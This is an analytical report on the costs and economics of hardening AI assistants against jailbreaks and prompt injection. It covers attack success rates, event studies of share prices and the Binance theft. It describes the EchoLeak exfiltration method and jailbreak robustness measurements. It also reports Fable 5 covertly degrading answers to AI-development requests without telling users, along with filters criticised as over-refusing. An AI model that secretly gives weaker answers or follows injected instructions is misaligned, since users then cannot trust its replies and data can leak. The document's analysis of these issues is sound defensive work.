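A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a deployer gives its model, such as "You are a customer-service assistant for a furniture shop". These instructions can change how easily a jailbreak works, even when they are unrelated to safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreak prompts against models with no special instructions, then sent them unchanged to the same models with different system prompts.

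One test used 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared online. Without a role, the jailbreaks worked 14 percent of the time. The success rate was 10 percentage points lower when the model played a performance engineer and 50 points higher when it played a philosophy tutor. Another test used personality descriptions. Telling a small Llama 2 model to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate on 50 harmful requests from 2 to 58 percent. The same instruction made no difference to a second attack on the same model, so reading the prompt would not have been enough to predict its effect.

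Park and colleagues also report that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of five personalities made the jailbreak more successful. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the six results for each combination (five personalities and the baseline) fell in random order, at least one personality would beat the baseline five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the swings is better evidence. But all seven models were small, open and old, and one of the three attacks already succeeded at least 88 percent of the time against five of them without a personality. A retailer therefore can't use the experiment to predict how much a personality would change its own assistant's vulnerability.

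The robustness of current models also depends on their settings. Many can "think", or write out reasoning before they answer, and a deployer may switch this off to get faster and cheaper replies. Anthropic reports that 0.18 percent of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded with thinking and 3.57 percent without it. The setting can also change by accident. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default had changed.

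A safeguard meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with hacking seems to have made its coding agents more vulnerable to attack. Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes requests that look like dangerous hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64 percent of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two models received different requests, so their results aren't directly comparable, and the hand-over made no difference on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

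The retailer should therefore test the finished assistant with its real instructions, tools and settings, and test it again whenever the retailer or the supplier changes any of them.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's robustness by how long its experts must work to find a universal jailbreak. The measure reflects adaptive attacks, because the experts change their approach whenever one fails.

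AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long on the second model. Xander Davies of AISI gave the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

If such an expert costs €100 an hour, the price of a jailbreak rose from about €17 to €700. That increase does much more to deter a casual attacker than a well-funded group. The €700 figure also overstates the protection once someone has found a jailbreak, because they can post the technique for others to copy in a minute. The safeguard then stays broken until the developer notices and fixes it.

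The gain was also very uneven. Davies reports that getting past safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, and those from others took about five hours. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement to companies' deliberate work on a few kinds of request. So a company can't assume that a more capable model will be more robust. The retailer's main worry about jailbreaks is probably an assistant that insults a customer or writes something obscene in the shop's name, which is closer to the ten-minute category than to biological misuse.

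These timings are a year old, and the best-defended systems appear to have improved since. The latest Constitutional Classifiers went through 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, but those hours aren't directly comparable to AISI's measure because many participants shared them.

### Is the problem solvable?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre all expect attackers to keep fooling language models some of the time. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which persist because scammers invent new stories. If David C of the National Cyber Security Centre is right that a language model has no separate channel for instructions, training can make attacks succeed less often, but nothing about the model guarantees that they will always fail.

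PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported that Anthropic still considered a success rate of about 1 percent for attacks on its browser agent a meaningful risk. To reduce that risk, Anthropic adds layers of defense, so an attack has to get past both a probe on the inputs and a check on the agent's actions. If each layer stopped 90 percent of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 1 percent would get through both.

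The model's failures and the probe's failures do seem to be related, though. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, probes removed 80 percent of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only 19 percent of those on Claude Sonnet 5, which was harder to fool (both models had thinking on). Apparently, attacks that could fool Sonnet 5 could often fool the probe too. A team that multiplies the failure rates of its layers will therefore underestimate how often attacks succeed.

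Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", called the first Chrome extension's 11.2 percent attack success rate "catastrophic" in 2025 and questioned whether anyone could build a safe browser agent. Even a 1 percent success rate is hard to accept for anything that can move money or read private mail when the attacker can try again.

People who design systems to contain a fooled model mostly accept this argument, but reply that the model doesn't have to be reliable if ordinary software limits what it can do. CaMeL, ToolFence and SPIDES all work this way, and their protection doesn't weaken as attackers practise. The retailer's €50 limit holds however many times someone fools the email reader, and whether the model is playing a philosophy tutor or a performance engineer.

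Containment fails if the rules are too loose, if an employee adds a powerful tool and forgets to set rules for it, or if users approve requests without reading them. It also limits only what an agent does, so an agent that can't send money can still give its user a false summary of a web page that an attacker has doctored. It offers almost no protection against jailbreaks, where the answer itself is harmful and there is no action to block. A developer worried about weapons instructions has to rely on the uncertain protection of refusals and filters, or withhold the capability.

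So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody has shown how to build a general-purpose model that attackers can't fool, but a company can make some particular harms impossible if it accepts that its agent will no longer be able to finish some tasks. PYMNTS describes Microsoft as working on both hardening and containment, with hardened system prompts, a technique for marking off untrusted text, an attack detector, and FIDES, a containment system similar to CaMeL.

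### What the money buys

When an attack succeeds only some of the time, hardening makes it more expensive. Suppose each attempt to talk the retailer's assistant into a false €50 refund costs a fraudster 40 cents, counting time and fresh accounts. At a 1 percent success rate, a refund takes 100 attempts on average and costs €40, which leaves a profit of €10. If better filters cut the rate to 0.5 percent, the same refund costs €80, so the fraud is unprofitable even though some attempts still succeed.

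The filter is good enough because the assistant can pay out no more than €50. If the limit were €5,000, an attack costing €80 would still be very profitable. Even with the €50 limit, if a new technique raises the success rate to 2 percent, a refund costs the fraudster €20 and the fraud becomes profitable again, although the filter hasn't changed since launch.

The retailer should therefore budget for hardening by the month, as it does for fraud checks on card payments. The budget covers repeating the attack tests with current techniques, updating filters, reading the logs and keeping someone available to switch off the refund tool when a new attack spreads. If the retailer buys its filters, it should ask how often the supplier updates them and against which attackers. The €50 limit is much cheaper to maintain, since the retailer only has to check that nobody has raised it.

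## What does a public failure cost a company?

The retailer can calculate the cost of false refunds by adding up the payments. The cost of a news story about an assistant that leaked customers' addresses is much harder to calculate, because much of the damage would be sales that never happen. Researchers who want a single figure often use share prices, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn. If the price drops when the news comes out, the drop is the investors' estimate of the failure's total cost to the company.

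### Separating the news from the noise

Share prices move every day anyway, so researchers use an event study, which measures how far a share price departed from its expected path after a piece of news. Suppose the retailer is publicly traded and worth €2 billion. From about a year of ordinary trading, a researcher finds that its shares usually move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent the whole market moves. She then uses that ratio to calculate the expected path for the days around the news.

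| Day | Market | Expected move in the shares | Actual move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.5% | −0.1% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.0% | −0.8% |
| Day after | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.7% | +0.1% |

The shares lost 2 percent on the day of the news, but a fall in the wider market accounts for 1.2 points of that. The remaining 0.8 percent is a loss of €16 million in market value.

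One result like this proves almost nothing, since shares often move 0.8 percent for no clear reason. Researchers therefore average the differences over many companies and divide the average by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance, to get a t-value. If the news had no effect, a t-value beyond about 2 in either direction would occur about one time in 20, so researchers treat it as statistically significant.

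### AI failures and share prices

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, collected 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures cost the most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

The difference between small and large companies makes sense, because one faulty product can be most of a small company's business. The order of the four types is less useful for decisions about hardening, because an attack can cause any of them. A doctored photo that fools a refund system produces an inaccurate decision, while a prompt injection that extracts customer records produces a privacy failure. Investors might forgive a company that was attacked, or they might worry more because attackers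 can repeat a successful attack.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger average short-term fall of 21.04 percent at five US banks and financial firms that had AI incidents. Other financial companies lost 0.13 percent over three days.

Five firms are too few to support a general figure. If four of them had fallen by 5 percent and one by 85, the average would be 21 percent, though no firm fell by close to that amount. With so few firms, unrelated bad news at any one of them can also distort the average. The study found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow, but firms already in trouble may be more likely to have incidents. A bank that used the 21 percent figure to set its hardening budget would be relying on what happened to the worst one or two of the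 five.

### Cyberattacks and share prices

Cyberattacks have happened to many more companies, so studies of them have larger samples. In *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) studied 776 news reports of attacks on US listed companies from 2012 to 2022 and report that a company loses $309 million in market value on the day of the news.

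That figure is the average fall of 0.15 percent multiplied by the companies' average value of about $206 billion. Multiplying two averages can mislead badly. If a company worth $400 billion doesn't move and one worth $10 billion falls 0.3 percent, the average fall is 0.15 percent and the average value is $205 billion, which gives a loss of about $308 million each. The real losses are zero and $30 million, an average of $15 million. The estimate could also be too low, if the largest companies fell by the largest percentages. The percentage is therefore safer to use than the dollar figure.

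The fall grows for a few days and then gets lost in the noise:

| Trading days counted, centred on the news | Average fall | t-value (sign dropped) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 2.16 |
| 3 | 0.30% | 2.22 |
| 5 | 0.36% | 1.86 |
| 11 | 0.39% | 1.52 |
| 21 | 0.19% | 0.57 |

The shares may have recovered, or the longer periods may have taken in more unrelated news. Results varied widely, with one company's shares falling 28 percent and another's rising 33 percent over three days, relative to expectations. Shares fell further after a company's first attack, after attacks covered by prominent outlets such as the Financial Times or CNN, and in finance, energy and retail.

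Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues applied a stricter test to the same years in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*. Across 167 incidents at 73 North American companies, shares fell by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 percent over three days, depending on the method, which is close to what earlier researchers had found. But after correcting for two known biases, the team could no longer rule out that the drop was due to chance.

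One bias comes from volatility. News of an attack makes some shares drop and others jump, so prices vary more around the news than in the quiet months the researcher used as a baseline, and a standard error based on those months is too small. The correction divides each company's result by how much its shares usually move, then estimates the uncertainty from how much those scaled results vary across companies around the time of the news.

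The other bias comes from treating related share price movements as independent evidence. Most of the companies were in technology, and technology shares tend to rise and fall together, so two falls may have one cause. The correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their unexplained movements. With 48 companies and an r of only 0.012, the multiplier is 1.25, which makes the standard error a quarter larger.

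Maréchal and colleagues applied both corrections to 126 incidents at 48 companies with complete price records. The average fall was 0.84 percent, with an uncorrected t-value of 2.58, which appears statistically significant. Allowing for correlation reduced the t-value to 2.10, and also allowing for volatility reduced it to 1.23. Most of the reduction therefore came from the volatility correction.

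The correlation correction may be too strict for this sample. Correlation between two companies' share movements distorts the result only if their incidents happen at about the same time, and these incidents were spread over nearly nine years. But removing the correction would raise the final t-value to only about 1.5, so the conclusion would not change.

The two cyberattack studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found an average share-price fall of less than 1 percent, but they disagree about whether chance could explain it. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's three-day fall would have been statistically insignificant if its standard error had been about an eighth larger. Maréchal and colleagues' result doesn't show that attacks cost companies nothing. If its t-value of 1.23 is converted to an ordinary 95 percent margin of error, the 0.84 percent fall they found is compatible with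 anything from a fall of about 2.2 percent to a rise of about 0.5 percent. For the €2 billion retailer, a fall of 0.3 percent would be €6 million and a fall of 0.84 percent about €17 million, and neither would stand out from its share price's ordinary weekly movement.

Data breaches are a partial exception. Maréchal and colleagues found that they cost companies about 1.3 percent on average. They compared eleven types of incident, and with that many, one will often look significant by luck. But luck is a less likely explanation here, because a 2003 study had already found that breaches of confidential data hurt share prices while other security breaches didn't. Maréchal and colleagues also highlight a 5.2 percent fall for healthcare companies, but that estimate isn't statistically significant.

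All this evidence is only distantly related to jailbreaks and prompt injections. The cyberattacks mostly involved stolen data, software flaws, ransomware and hijacked social media accounts, and the samples end in 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. The studies of AI failures mostly cover systems that failed without being attacked. A team can reasonably use the data-breach figure for an assistant that might leak customer records, because investors would probably care more about the leak than how it happened. But the team has no comparable figure for an assistant that somebody persuades to write obscenities.

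### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It is the largest loss in which attackers are known to have used a company's own AI tool against it. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the exchange's initial report, which describes a campaign of several months:

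1. In June an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
2. In September the attackers posed as executives hiring for another company and gave a second employee a coding test. The test contained malicious code, which infected his work computer.
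3. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' machines. One had permission to put new software onto Binance's servers.
4. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to put their own program there, and it emptied the wallets.

Reporters and experts have disagreed about what part AI played in the Binance theft. The day after it, analysts told The National that they saw no sign that AI was involved (*Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, 2026). After Binance published its report, Landymore (2026) blamed staff who let AI write their code, under the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed complacency, called the theft preventable and said the attackers had used AI to speed up their analysis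 of Binance's systems, according to The National's *Binance founder suggests security complacency before $6.3bn hack* (2026).

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gave the most careful account, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers the hijacked internal tool the only new element. For everything else, the attackers used standard methods, such as poisoned software, a fake recruiter and reused passwords, and "none of it required a model".

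Segal's account fits the published sequence of events better than the headline about vibe coding does. The attackers used the AI coding tool in June as bait, and any popular program would have worked. If they used AI to study Binance's systems, it made them faster, but hardening Binance's AI products would not have stopped them. Only the step on 20 October involved one of Binance's AI products.

Even that step may not have been a failure of adversarial robustness. The attackers were working from an employee's computer, and the published accounts don't indicate that they had to trick the model. If the tool carried out what looked like an employee's request, a perfectly robust model would have done the same. Limits on the tool's permissions would have helped more. David C's rule about privileges also applies here, since an engineer has no right to take over a colleague's computer and a tool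 acting for that engineer shouldn't be able to help anyone do it.

Nobody can say how much of the $6.3 billion to attribute to the AI tool. It might have made the theft possible or only saved the attackers a week. Without it, they would have needed another way onto those two machines, but they were persistent. Binance says it stopped 57 other attacks with suspected links to North Korea in 2026. A company that treats the full $6.3 billion as the cost of a weak AI tool therefore overstates the case for hardening, although the incident is a good reason to check what its internal tools can reach.

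An AI-related loss can easily be mistaken for an attack on AI. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, reports that Coinkite, the Canadian maker of the Coldcard device for storing bitcoin, used AI tools to review the device's software. The tools missed a serious flaw, and thieves took over $100 million. The AI tools made an ordinary mistake, and nobody attacked them. Better reviewing might have prevented the loss, but hardening the AI against attackers would not have.

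### Flaws without a known loss

Security researchers have found serious prompt injection flaws in office software before any known attacker did. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed one, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it could retrieve that email along with other material, follow the instructions and put confidential text in the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image from the attacker's server, sending the text with the request. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

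Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had not affected any customers. The flaw in Bunq's banking assistant had a similar outcome. Both companies had to pay for the repair, but neither case produced a customer loss that a team could include in a budget.

The number of known losses from prompt injection is a lower bound, so it offers less reassurance than it seems to. A customer who pays a fraudster can see the money leave, but text copied through an image request leaves little for anyone to notice. Companies also have little reason to announce a small loss that nobody else has discovered. A team therefore can't use the number of known losses to estimate how often the flaw in its own assistant would lead to one.

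### Costs that share prices miss

Event studies cover only listed companies, and the ones that have suffered well-known attacks are mostly very large, so accounting costs are a better guide for smaller companies. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sasha Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, which found a median cost of $170,000 and an average of $6 million. A few enormous losses pull the average up, so a retailer that plans for the typical incident will be badly short of money after one of the rare, enormous ones. Romanosky's median was about the size of a typical company's annual IT security budget, which suggests that modest spending on security may be rational for many companies.

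Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite IBM's survey of 604 organisations, in which the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. In an earlier edition, the average for retailers was $2.96 million. Both figures are far below $309 million, partly because the surveyed organisations are much smaller than companies worth $206 billion. IBM sells security services, so it has an interest in the result.

A company keeps paying for repairs and lawyers after the few days that an event study measures. Binance rebuilt or replaced the affected systems and tightened its control over staff computers. The Block's *Binance*, which is generally favourable to the exchange, says that issuers of stablecoins (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) froze about half of the stolen money. Some of them won't return it without a court order. Binance obtained a worldwide freezing order in Abu Dhabi on 18 November,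 and the US Justice Department got court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. Until the courts finish, Binance won't know whether it has lost $6.3 billion or about half that.

Lost contracts take even longer to appear. A business customer that reads about an attack in October may choose another supplier when its contract ends in June, without publicly giving the attack as the reason. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study that followed companies for a year after data breaches and found that their shares did 3.5 percent worse than expected. That is several times the three-day fall, but many other causes could have contributed over a year. A developer can lose sales more suddenly if a government steps in, as Anthropic did when a US order led it to suspend Fable 5.

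Share prices also leave out harm that the company doesn't expect to pay for. Binance covered its customers' losses with its own money. If it had refused, the same theft would have cost Binance less at first and its customers billions more. A shop whose AI assistant leaks home addresses may lose a few million euros in value while thousands of people spend years dealing with fraudsters. If a jailbroken model helped someone make a weapon, the victims might never have heard of the developer, and its shares would fall only by as much as investors expected lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers to cost it.

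## Do users and customers reward a more robust product?

A more robust product brings in more revenue only if it changes what customers do. Their actions can differ from what they say they want and what they believe about the product. A customer may tell a survey that security matters most to her, believe that a retailer's assistant is secure because she has never had a problem with it, and keep using it after a leak because the shop sells the cheapest lamps. A common argument for hardening, that a more robust product should win customers because people prefer products they trust, doesn't separate these three things.

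### Paying for something nobody can see

Suppose two shops run similar assistants, and one in every 10,000 messages an assistant reads is an attack on the customer it is serving. Attacks succeed 1 percent of the time against the first assistant and 50 percent of the time against the second. If the second assistant reads 100 messages while serving a customer, that customer has about a 0.5 percent chance of suffering a successful attack. The other 99.5 percent of such customers would have had the same experience at the first shop, because customers don't notice failed attacks.

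Economists call the likely result a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, whose buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Suppose hardening an assistant costs a shop €2 per customer per year, and customers would pay €5 more for a hardened assistant if they could recognise one. Because they can't, they pay the same for both, and a shop that hardens earns €2 less per customer. Some shops then stop hardening. Customers who realise this expect less and pay less, which makes hardening even less attractive. Eventually only weak products are left, even though customers value the protection at more than it costs.

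The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a shop gains from robustness only what customers will pay for it. This is wrong for refund fraud but closer to the truth for phishing, where the customer bears most of the loss. The second is that customers can't tell a compromised product from a sound one, which researchers have tested directly.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people they were trying out a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each had to set up a work laptop with its help, choosing a password and configuring the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen lock. For the first three tasks the chatbot gave mostly sound advice. The researchers then secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters, and recorded what people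 did on the computer.

Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Nobody reported suspecting that the chatbot was compromised, although the closing questions asked whether its answers were trustworthy and reliable. Participants did notice a drop in quality, and trusted the good version in 34 of 42 ratings but the bad version in only 11 of 28. They blamed the bad advice on the ordinary unreliability of chatbots. One participant had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them anyway because they had no experience with firewalls.

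Trust was also a poor guide to the quality of the chatbot's security advice. Participants trusted the chatbot less when it gave the wrong location for a button on the screen, because they could see the mistake. Few questioned the poor security advice that even the good version sometimes gave. A company could therefore probably raise trust more cheaply by correcting its chatbot's menu directions than by hardening the chatbot.

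The study was very small, excluded security professionals and gave participants no internet access to check anything, so the share who obeyed may be higher than it would be in practice. It supports the assumption that ordinary users can't recognise a compromised assistant. It doesn't show whether they would stop using the product after learning it was compromised, because the experiment ended when the researchers told them.

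Unsolicited complaints are a second source of evidence. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the risks that Reddit users described in 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. The posts and comments were written between late 2022 and June 2025. Security and resilience accounted for 9.27 percent of the reported risks, compared with 58.39 percent for reliability, which covers made-up facts and misunderstood requests.

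Even 9 percent overstates how much users talk about attacks, because the category includes service outages. Claude got an unusually high share of security complaints largely because it was often unavailable. One user's report of getting a chatbot to agree that eggs are dairy counted as a prompt injection, and another user found it "hilarious" how easily DeepSeek went off the rails. The low share fits the lemons argument, since people can't complain about attacks they don't see, but it fits equally well with attacks being rare or users not minding them. Someone choosing a chatbot by its reputation on Reddit would have learned more about outages than about robustness.

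### What people say about security

Survey answers about security depend heavily on how the question is asked. People readily choose security from a list, but far fewer mention it when explaining their own behaviour. F-Secure, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 consumers in the US and UK for *AI chatbots* (2026). Of the 280 who didn't use chatbots, 16.1 percent gave scams as a reason. Given a list of security features, 46.1 percent of the same group chose protection against AI-generated scams, more than chose any other feature.

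In the same survey, 51.4 percent of non-users said they still wouldn't use a chatbot if it came with a strong security guarantee. That share was 70 percent among those whose only objection was distrust and 51 percent among those who simply saw no need for one. Those groups had only 73 and 72 people, so the gap could be as small as 3 points. F-Secure has an interest in finding that security sells, which makes this discouraging result more believable than the 46 percent. Among people who already used chatbots, 83.9 percent had at least two concerns but still used them at least weekly.

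*Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a December 2024 survey of 123 American users, found that people generally thought harmful outputs unlikely, and that frequent users trusted chatbots more and saw less risk. Using a chatbot without trouble may build trust, or people who trust chatbots may use them more. The survey left out malicious uses because users can't observe them directly, so it doesn't show what people believe about attacks.

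### Would people pay for a label?

If the problem is that buyers can't see robustness, a trustworthy label might solve it. The closest experiment is about data leaks. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35, with 50 coins equal to a dollar. To get the personalised basket, people had to share personal data. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more. A comparison group faced the same risk of the same surcharge, but from a lottery instead of a leak.

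When participants knew that the risk was exactly 30 percent, about half chose the personalised basket, whether they faced a data leak or a lottery. When they knew only that the risk was between 10 and 50 percent, 56 percent of the lottery group chose the personalised basket, compared with 42 percent of those who risked leaking data about their preferences and 34 percent of those who risked leaking their age, gender and income. People seem to have been more willing to risk their data when they knew the exact probability of a leak.

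Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than they thought the label was worth. People who had chosen the personalised basket bid 17.7 coins on average, and the rest bid 13.6. At a 30 percent risk, the label would save a user of the personalised basket 9 coins on average, and its monetary value could not exceed 15 coins for anyone. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people want verified protection and will overpay for it.

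That conclusion is probably too strong. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so people who didn't know what to bid and chose something near the middle would also have averaged about 15. The lottery group, which had no privacy at stake, bid about as much as the others. The sums were also small, since 17.7 coins is 35 cents. The clearest sign that privacy mattered came after the draw, when people who learned their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while people who had lost the lottery didn't.

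Evidence from real shops is less encouraging. Erlei and colleagues cite field experiments in which many shoppers refused to pay even a modest premium for a more private option. Apple requires privacy labels on apps, but researchers have found that the labels often don't match what the apps do. If sellers can write their own labels with little checking, buyers know little more than they would without them. The experiment's label was also perfect, whereas a label for a chatbot could at most report an attack success rate against certain attackers on a certain date.

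### Users do see refusals

Most users will probably notice the retailer's filter only if it blocks one of their own honest requests, which may well happen. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that how much a refusal annoys people depends on its wording, in an experiment where 480 Americans rated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies.

Each participant used four chatbots, one each for offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy, and made two requests to each. The requests sounded neutral, and the researchers supplied the motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone looking for jokes to offend people with. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles. After each reply, participants rated on seven-point scales how helpful, satisfying,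 transparent and frustrating it was, and whether they would use the chatbot again.

| Reply style | What the chatbot does | Reaction compared with a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives everything the user asked for | (baseline) |
| Partial answer | Gives general information and leaves out usable detail, without saying that it is refusing | Worse, but by less than half as much as a flat refusal |
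| Explained refusal | Declines and gives the reason | In between |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | In between, slightly worse than an explanation |
| Flat refusal | Declines in a sentence | Worst |

Whether the reply matched what people expected explained most of the differences in ratings. The assigned motive made almost no difference on its own, but people assigned bad intentions reacted more negatively to refusals than people assigned innocent ones. A company therefore can't treat angry feedback about a refusal as evidence that it blocked an honest customer.

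People also preferred full answers when they were playing the role of someone with harmful aims. A company that adjusts its safeguards to raise satisfaction scores would therefore loosen them for everyone, including the people it most wants to stop.

Participants were role-playing a single exchange, had no real need for the answer, and only said whether they would return. Still, the gap between styles was large enough to make rewording refusals look like a good investment, since it costs little and need not let more attacks through. Few products seem to have done this. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models, all now old, seldom gave partial answers, and that the reward models developers use to score answers during training often ranked partial answers last among the refusal styles.

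The researchers defined partial answers as replies that look cooperative but are deliberately vague. Participants weren't told this, and they rated partial answers as more transparent than flat refusals. Real users may eventually find out that the vagueness is deliberate, a drawback the experiment couldn't measure.

### The limits that Anthropic hid

Users found out about something similar within hours when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the 319-page system card, the document describing the model's safety tests, contained a paragraph about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Fable 5 would detect these requests and give weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about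 0.03 percent of traffic.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research while sabotaging others. Some reviewers weren't bothered. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, focused on how far Fable 5 outperformed other public models rather than on the restrictions.

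Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation, which describes a real engineering tradeoff. Attackers learn from the refusals they see, so a visible safeguard has to withstand repeated probing and takes time to build. A hidden safeguard gives them no such feedback, so it can target a narrower range of requests and will block fewer harmless ones by mistake. Anthropic had hidden the limits to launch quickly with very few false refusals.

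After the change, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user each time, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic warned that people might see more false refusals while it adjusted the filters. Simon Willison welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

The anger was out of proportion to the three in 10,000 requests affected, probably because nobody could tell whether their own request was one of them. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning therefore had reason to be suspicious. Erlei and colleagues' participants reacted similarly when they couldn't tell how likely a leak was. The critics were mostly AI researchers and policy experts, though, and their reaction may not be typical of people who use Fable 5 to write marketing copy.

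Users also complained that the visible biology and cybersecurity filters, which had a wide safety margin, blocked too much. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and praised the model, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, combined the two complaints by joking that the model would refuse to help with AI for cancer and become "a bit dumb" about AI for Alzheimer's disease.

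Both visible safeguards and a hidden one therefore annoyed people. The retailer has an easier choice because it has little reason to hide a refusal. It can tell the customer that the assistant can't handle the message and forward the message to an employee.

### Where the money went

Complaints matter to a company mainly if customers then spend less. The best public data on what American businesses pay for AI come from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software. Its monthly index gives the share of its business customers that pay each AI supplier. The table combines figures from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

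| Month in 2026 | Share of businesses paying Anthropic | Share paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

In June, Anthropic faced the dispute over hidden limits and then suspended Fable 5 on the US government's orders. In July, its share rose by 1.1 percentage points, more than four times OpenAI's gain. If either event drove businesses away, they were too few to show up in these figures.

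The larger jump after April is harder to interpret. July's gains imply that Anthropic had about 42.4 percent in June and OpenAI about 39.5, so both had gained seven or eight points in two months. OpenAI had grown by only 0.3 points in the year to April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. The sudden jump at both companies suggests that Ramp may have changed its sample or method. The monthly changes are safer to use, as is the gap between the companies, which widened from 2.1 points in April to 4.2 in October.

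The index counts a business as a customer whether it spends $20 or $2 million. A company that moved nearly all its work from Anthropic to OpenAI but kept one Claude subscription would leave Anthropic's figure unchanged. This matters because Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the two developers' revenue. In October, Anthropic's share of businesses rose another 1.1 points, while spending on its models' tokens grew by 0.5 percent and spending on OpenAI's by 2.1 percent. Large firms that use other expense systems don't appear in the index at all (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

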